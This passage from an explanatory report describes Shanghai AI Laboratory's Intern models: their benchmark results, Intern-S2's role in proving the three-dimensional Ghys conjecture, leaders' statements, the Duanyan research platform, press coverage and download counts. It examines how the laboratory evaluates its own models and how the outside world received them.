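Its lead over American models on scientific reasoning has also narrowed. On the SciReasoner benchmark, Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5 in early 2026, against 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 13.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By August, Intern-S2-Preview had scored 63.97, against 61.15 for GPT-5.5 and 60.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The American models' jump may partly reflect different test settings, since the earlier test was run with the models' extended reasoning turned off and the later report gives no setting.

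Developers could download the weights of Intern-S2 itself by 21 September, according to *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (赵, 2026), an article on new models available through China's national supercomputing network. The article doesn't name the base model of Intern-S2.

### The three-dimensional Ghys conjecture

On 15 October 2026 the laboratory announced that Intern-S2 had helped prove the three-dimensional case of a conjecture that the French mathematician Étienne Ghys made in 1995.

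The conjecture concerns Anosov diffeomorphisms, motions that stretch some directions at every point of a space and shrink all the others. A simple example takes a point (x, y) on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, to (2x + y, x + y), keeping only the fractional part of each coordinate. Each step stretches one direction by a factor of about 2.62 and shrinks another to about 0.38 of its length. Ghys considered finite spaces without edges whose coordinates are complex numbers, and Anosov diffeomorphisms that respect this complex structure. He conjectured that every such motion becomes an algebraic example like this one, on a torus or a related space, after a change of coordinates.

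Ghys proved the conjecture in complex dimension two. Zhang (2026), in *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms*, proved it in any dimension when either the stretching or the shrinking part has complex dimension one. This covers dimension three, where one of the parts must have dimension one. In dimension four, both parts can have dimension two, and the general conjecture remains open.

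The proof has three main steps. Zhang first showed that the space must have the overall shape of a torus, which Ghys had proved only under an extra assumption about how the motion mixes the space. But from dimension three onwards, a space with this shape can still have a non-standard complex structure. *Invariant complex structures for affine automorphisms*, a June 2026 paper, still listed as open whether such a space could carry one of these motions. Zhang then showed that the stretching and shrinking directions both vary in a way that respects the complex structure, and finally used this to rule out the non-standard structures.

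Intern-S2 did much of the exploration. Its first attempt was a 400-page report, according to *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. In seven further batches, the system expanded its map of the problem from 15 to 389 sub-problems and produced over a thousand pages of derivations, with dozens of new lines of argument.

The mathematicians directed the search. Disheng Xu, a professor at Great Bay University and a visiting scholar at the laboratory, had earlier worked on the three-dimensional case with the Fields medallist Artur Avila without finding a workable approach. He had also helped to improve the system by pointing out its weaknesses on real research problems. According to 朱 (2026), in *我科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题*, Xu brought in a former student, Jiesong Zhang, after the first report. The two found a promising opening in the model's output, judged which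 routes were dead ends and gave the system hints for its next attempt.

Zhang is the sole author of the resulting paper, which is about 18 pages long. The paper states that an internal version of Intern-S2 helped develop the ideas and arguments over several rounds of dialogue, and that Zhang independently checked all of them. Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model to Solve First World-Class* (2026) credits a team led by Xu, whom the paper thanks for discussions and for arranging the visit. In *中国科研团队依托国产大模型 攻克三维Ghys猜想世界级数学难题*, a report for the state broadcaster, 盛 (2026) credits the AI with the long derivations and the researchers with choosing the direction. None of these accounts identifies who first thought of any particular step, so the model's share of the decisive ideas is unknown.

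The correctness of the proof is much clearer. A team at Peking University, led by Bin Dong and Ruochuan Liu, translated all four main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. They also formalised the results by Ghys on which the proof relies. 雷峰网 reported that the work took about five days, used up to 100 AI agents at once, and produced about 550,000 lines of code. People then checked that the formal statements meant the same as those in the paper.

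雷峰网 also reported that Junyi Xie, an expert in the field, had tried the problem with GPT-6 and found no proof. This is weak evidence of which model is better, because two specialists repeatedly guided Intern-S2, and the article doesn't describe how much help GPT-6 received.

Qiao does not appear in any of these accounts of the proof. Zhang's paper thanks the "Intern team" as a group and only one of the laboratory's leaders by name, Bowen Zhou.

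## What the models were said to be for, and how outsiders received them

### What Qiao said

Two public statements about the models are attributed to Qiao. The first dates from 17 November 2021, when the laboratory, SenseTime and two universities introduced INTERN, the vision model that gave the later ones their name. In the launch announcement, SenseTime (2021) quoted Qiao, then the laboratory's assistant director. Qiao thought general vision depended on generalization, the ability to handle images and tasks unlike those in training, and on data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. With INTERN, Qiao said, "we can use one model to complete multiple tasks in the future".

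Here Qiao was describing Qiao's own research. The technical report *INTERN* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists Qiao as last author and corresponding author, the person who answers questions about a paper. That is a clearer sign of responsibility than Qiao's place in the author list for InternLM2.

INTERN's developers trained it in four stages. They began with a large collection of images and text from the internet, then trained "experts", each on one type of task, such as finding objects. Next they combined what the experts had learned, and finally they adapted the result to a particular field, such as medicine or driving. So the "one model" still needed some separate training for each use, although much less than a model trained from scratch.

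SenseTime reported results on 26 sets of test images, comparing INTERN with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures and text. INTERN's average error was 40.2% lower in classification, 47.3% lower in detecting objects, 34.8% lower in dividing an image into regions and 9.4% lower in estimating depth. These reductions are relative, so a 20% error rate in classification would fall to about 12%. CLIP was also a fairly weak baseline outside classification, because OpenAI had trained it to match pictures with captions. INTERN also used a tenth of the training examples for a task and beat earlier models that had used all of them, which better supports Qiao's point about data.

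Qiao's second statement, which Liu paraphrased rather than quoted, came at the launch of InternLM2 in January 2024. Qiao said that a gap remained between large language models and a trusted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people in every intellectual respect. In Qiao's view, more data and computing power had driven the rise of AI but could not solve the problems of "illusion" (evidently hallucination, or false output presented as fact), trust and controllability. Qiao expected scaling to remain the main way of developing these models, and wanted developers to make full use of other technical approaches too.

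This was a rather sober message for a product launch. Lin, interviewed for the same article, talked about summarizing financial reports and the industries that might benefit. Qiao's remarks were about language models in general, and Liu did not report which other routes Qiao had in mind. InternLM2's developers had worked extensively on human feedback, which can make a model more controllable without making it larger, but it would be a guess to say that Qiao meant this.

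A third statement may also be Qiao's. When the laboratory opened the OpenGVLab platform in February 2022, SenseTime (2022) quoted the laboratory's unnamed "Assistant Director" as hoping that the platform would help the industry explore and apply general vision. The speaker was probably Qiao, who had held that title three months earlier, but the laboratory may have had more than one assistant director. The remark is also too general to add much. Qiao may well have said more in talks and interviews that the launch coverage did not report.

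### Open release

Open release is the oldest of the laboratory's stated aims. According to Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime Launch Open-Source General Vision AI Platform* (2022), OpenGVLab would let developers build models for hundreds of visual tasks at lower cost. The laboratory also promised to share nearly 70 million labelled images. It released the image classification sets first and left the object detection sets for later.

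The laboratory had the same aim for its language models. In July 2024 it described its principle as "empowering innovation with sustained, high-quality open source", according to 猴君's repost of the InternLM2.5 announcement, *书生·浦语2.5开源,推理能力再创新标杆*. It also had a competitive motive. Cai and colleagues presented InternLM2 as an answer to the difficulty of reproducing the advances of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in open models. OpenGVLab, on its Hugging Face page, calls InternVL a "pioneering open-source alternative to GPT-4V", OpenAI's model for reading images.

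Zhou, the laboratory's director, has sounded less attached to openness as a general principle. In July 2026 he told reporters that open and closed models each have their value and that companies should choose according to their business model (范 and 江, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, on the Shanghai news site The Paper). This was advice to companies and doesn't imply any change in what the laboratory itself publishes.

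### One model that is also a specialist

The laboratory's second aim, combining general ability with specialist skill, is Zhou's idea in its present form. Kaiyan Zhang, Biqing Qi and Zhou introduced the concept of "Specialized Generalist" AI in a paper listed in *Large Language Model*, a publication list from Zhou's university group, Tsinghua C3I. INTERN, with Qiao as corresponding author, had already combined experts into one general model in 2021, so the laboratory had part of the idea before Zhou became director. It is unclear whether Zhou drew on it.

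In the July interview Zhou applied the idea to business, saying that a company should combine a general model with its own private abilities. He compared the general model to water and the company's system to a boat that rises with the water but is still steered by the company. For its scientific models, the laboratory instead puts the specialist knowledge into the general model itself. The biology module added to Intern-S2-Preview is closer to what Zhou described, because its developers left the main model unchanged.

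### Shusheng Duanyan and scientific discovery

On 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the laboratory launched a research platform called Shusheng Duanyan (书生·端砚). *Duanyan* means Duan inkstone, a prized stone on which scholars grind ink. Zhou said that the platform should be the scientist's inkstone. He described a *shusheng* as a generalist skilled in music, chess, calligraphy and painting, rather than an exam candidate who knows only the classics.

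张 (2021), in *商汤联合高校破除AI瓶颈*, an article in a Chinese electronics trade paper, gave a humbler explanation of the name Shusheng, as the image of a person who gains ability by constant study. The English name, Intern, similarly suggests a trainee.

Duanyan connects scientific models to analysis software, experimental data and laboratory robots. *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台* (董 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, described how researchers would use the platform to alter a protein. The researchers set a goal, and several models propose changes. The platform screens the proposals by computation, then directs robots to test the promising ones. The results inform the next round of designs.

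The platform also has a separate agent that checks references, calculations and results for hallucinations. This is relevant to the problem Qiao raised in 2024 and doesn't depend on a larger model, though nobody quoted in the Xinhua report connected it with Qiao. How much the agent helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the models it checks. 董 and 孙 gave no error rates, and no figures for how often the protein designs worked. Fu Xujun, who heads the laboratory's research platforms, told them the work was concentrated on the life sciences and materials for now.

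Zhou gave a fuller account of the purpose in September, two months after the launch, in a speech at a Shanghai innovation forum. According to the text of the speech, *AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革* (周, 2026), "scientific research is the next programming". Models improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can run their code and show whether it works. Zhou seems to hope that experiments can supply the same kind of feedback, and he listed a loop of real scientific verification among the things needed. The comparison is limited because a program may run in seconds, while a protein experiment can take days and costs money each time.

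Zhou called the larger goal "AGI for Science". The phrase is a little misleading, because he meant a partnership between AI and science that doesn't require AI to have reached general intelligence. A year earlier he had posed six questions about this partnership. He now judged that progress had been faster on language, work across disciplines and verification, and slower on the boundaries of knowledge, prediction and the creation of new sciences. He said no breakthrough had yet produced a new discipline. The Ghys proof, which the laboratory announced a month later, does not really change that assessment, because it settled a special case of a known conjecture.

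Zhou also insisted that human minds, curiosity and values should always hold the "compass" of scientific exploration. The Ghys work fits this description well, since two mathematicians directed it.

### What journalists made of the models

Early coverage often treated Shusheng as a SenseTime product. 张 described INTERN as a technical branch of SenseTime's computing platform and quoted Wang Xiaogang, the head of SenseTime's research institute, but not Qiao. Readers would have learned that the laboratory took part but had little reason to think it was the main developer.

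Much of the coverage also closely followed the developers' own wording. Yicai Global's article on OpenGVLab repeats whole sentences from SenseTime's announcement of the same day, including the claim that the models deliver "extremely high performance". The article shows that a business news service considered the launch newsworthy, but it does not independently assess the models.

According to a Shanghai newspaper report on InternLM2 (郜, 2024), the laboratory's researchers gave the model a transcript of a three-hour public meeting with its many wrong characters left uncorrected, and it picked out the key information and summarized the speakers' main points. This is closer to ordinary use than finding a planted fact in a long text, but the researchers chose the transcript and judged the summary themselves.

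Outside China, The Decoder was more critical of the first InternLM in 2023. It reported that the model trailed GPT-4 on exams and that, at recalling knowledge, it beat Meta's largest LLaMA model but trailed OpenAI's best models. These findings came from the developers' own report. The Shanghai government was also careful in 2026, attributing to the laboratory the description of Intern-S1-Pro as the largest model of its kind in the open-source community.

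### When the developer also writes the test

The laboratory evaluates its language models with OpenCompass and its image models with VLMEvalKit, both of which its own researchers develop. A reader may reasonably object that people who write a test can favour their own model, perhaps without noticing.

Open test code partly addresses this objection. Outsiders can read the exact wording of each question, see how many worked examples the model receives, and check how the program picks out the final answer. They could find a fault such as the program accepting "1/2" but rejecting "0.5". The laboratory also publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can repeat a test and see whether they get the same score.

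A repeatable test can still make a model look better than it is. For InternLM2, 郜 reported that the researchers defined six areas of ability and compared models on 55 sets of tests. Others can use the open code to repeat those tests, but this doesn't show whether a different selection would have ranked the models differently. Outsiders would need the training text to check whether a model was trained on similar questions. Results also depend on the settings for rival models. In its first SciReasoner comparison, for example, the laboratory turned off the American models' extended reasoning.

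In July 2024 the laboratory advertised a score of about 60 on MATH for its InternLM2.5 7B model, a gain of 100% over the previous generation. The base model scored 34.0, a gain of 68%. Both scores come from the laboratory, and both can be correct because the higher one belongs to a version with further training. A reader who saw only the announcement would have a much better impression of the model than one who saw only the base score.

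The Peking University team's computer check of the Ghys proof was far stricter than any of these benchmarks, but it could not measure how well Intern-S2 would do on another problem or with less help from experts.

### Downloads and developers

Download counts are a more direct sign of outside interest. In June 2026, ten months after the release of InternVL3.5, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Hugging Face page showed these download counts for three versions of the model, covering roughly the preceding month.

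| Version of InternVL3.5 | Parameters | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B-A3B | 31 billion | 56,700 | 37 |
| 38B | 38 billion | 20,000 | 30 |
| 241B-A28B | 241 billion | 10,400 | 124 |

The largest version had the most likes. It also had the fewest downloads, which is not surprising given the hardware it needs. The total of about 87,000 downloads suggests steady use, but it is not a count of users. One automated system can download a model many times, and a company that keeps its own copy may use it for months without adding to the count. All three versions contain a Qwen3 language model, so their popularity is evidence of interest in InternVL but very weak evidence of interest in InternLM.

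The laboratory also worked to find users for InternLM. On the day it released InternLM2, it opened a contest for applications, with the guidance of two city commissions and a district government. In March 2024 it began the second round of a training camp for developers, according to a notice on the website of MindSpore (2024), Huawei's AI software framework. These efforts show that the laboratory and the city wanted a community around the model, but not how many people went on using it.

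### In the shadow of Qwen and DeepSeek

Analysts of Chinese AI have tended to center their accounts on other developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, dated a shift in China's AI priorities to the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. InternLM3 came out the same month, also with open weights and an optional mode for long reasoning, but did not become a similar landmark.

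A year later, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists keynotes by leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent, but none by anyone from the Shanghai laboratory. This is only weak evidence that the laboratory had low standing, because Zhipu was one of the hosts and the list has no speaker from DeepSeek either, though DeepSeek was well known.

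The laboratory's own choices are more telling because its researchers knew InternLM best. By 2025 they were building most of their image models, and their main scientific model, on Qwen. InternLM's lack of large open models was probably part of the reason, but they also chose Qwen for most of the small versions of InternVL3.
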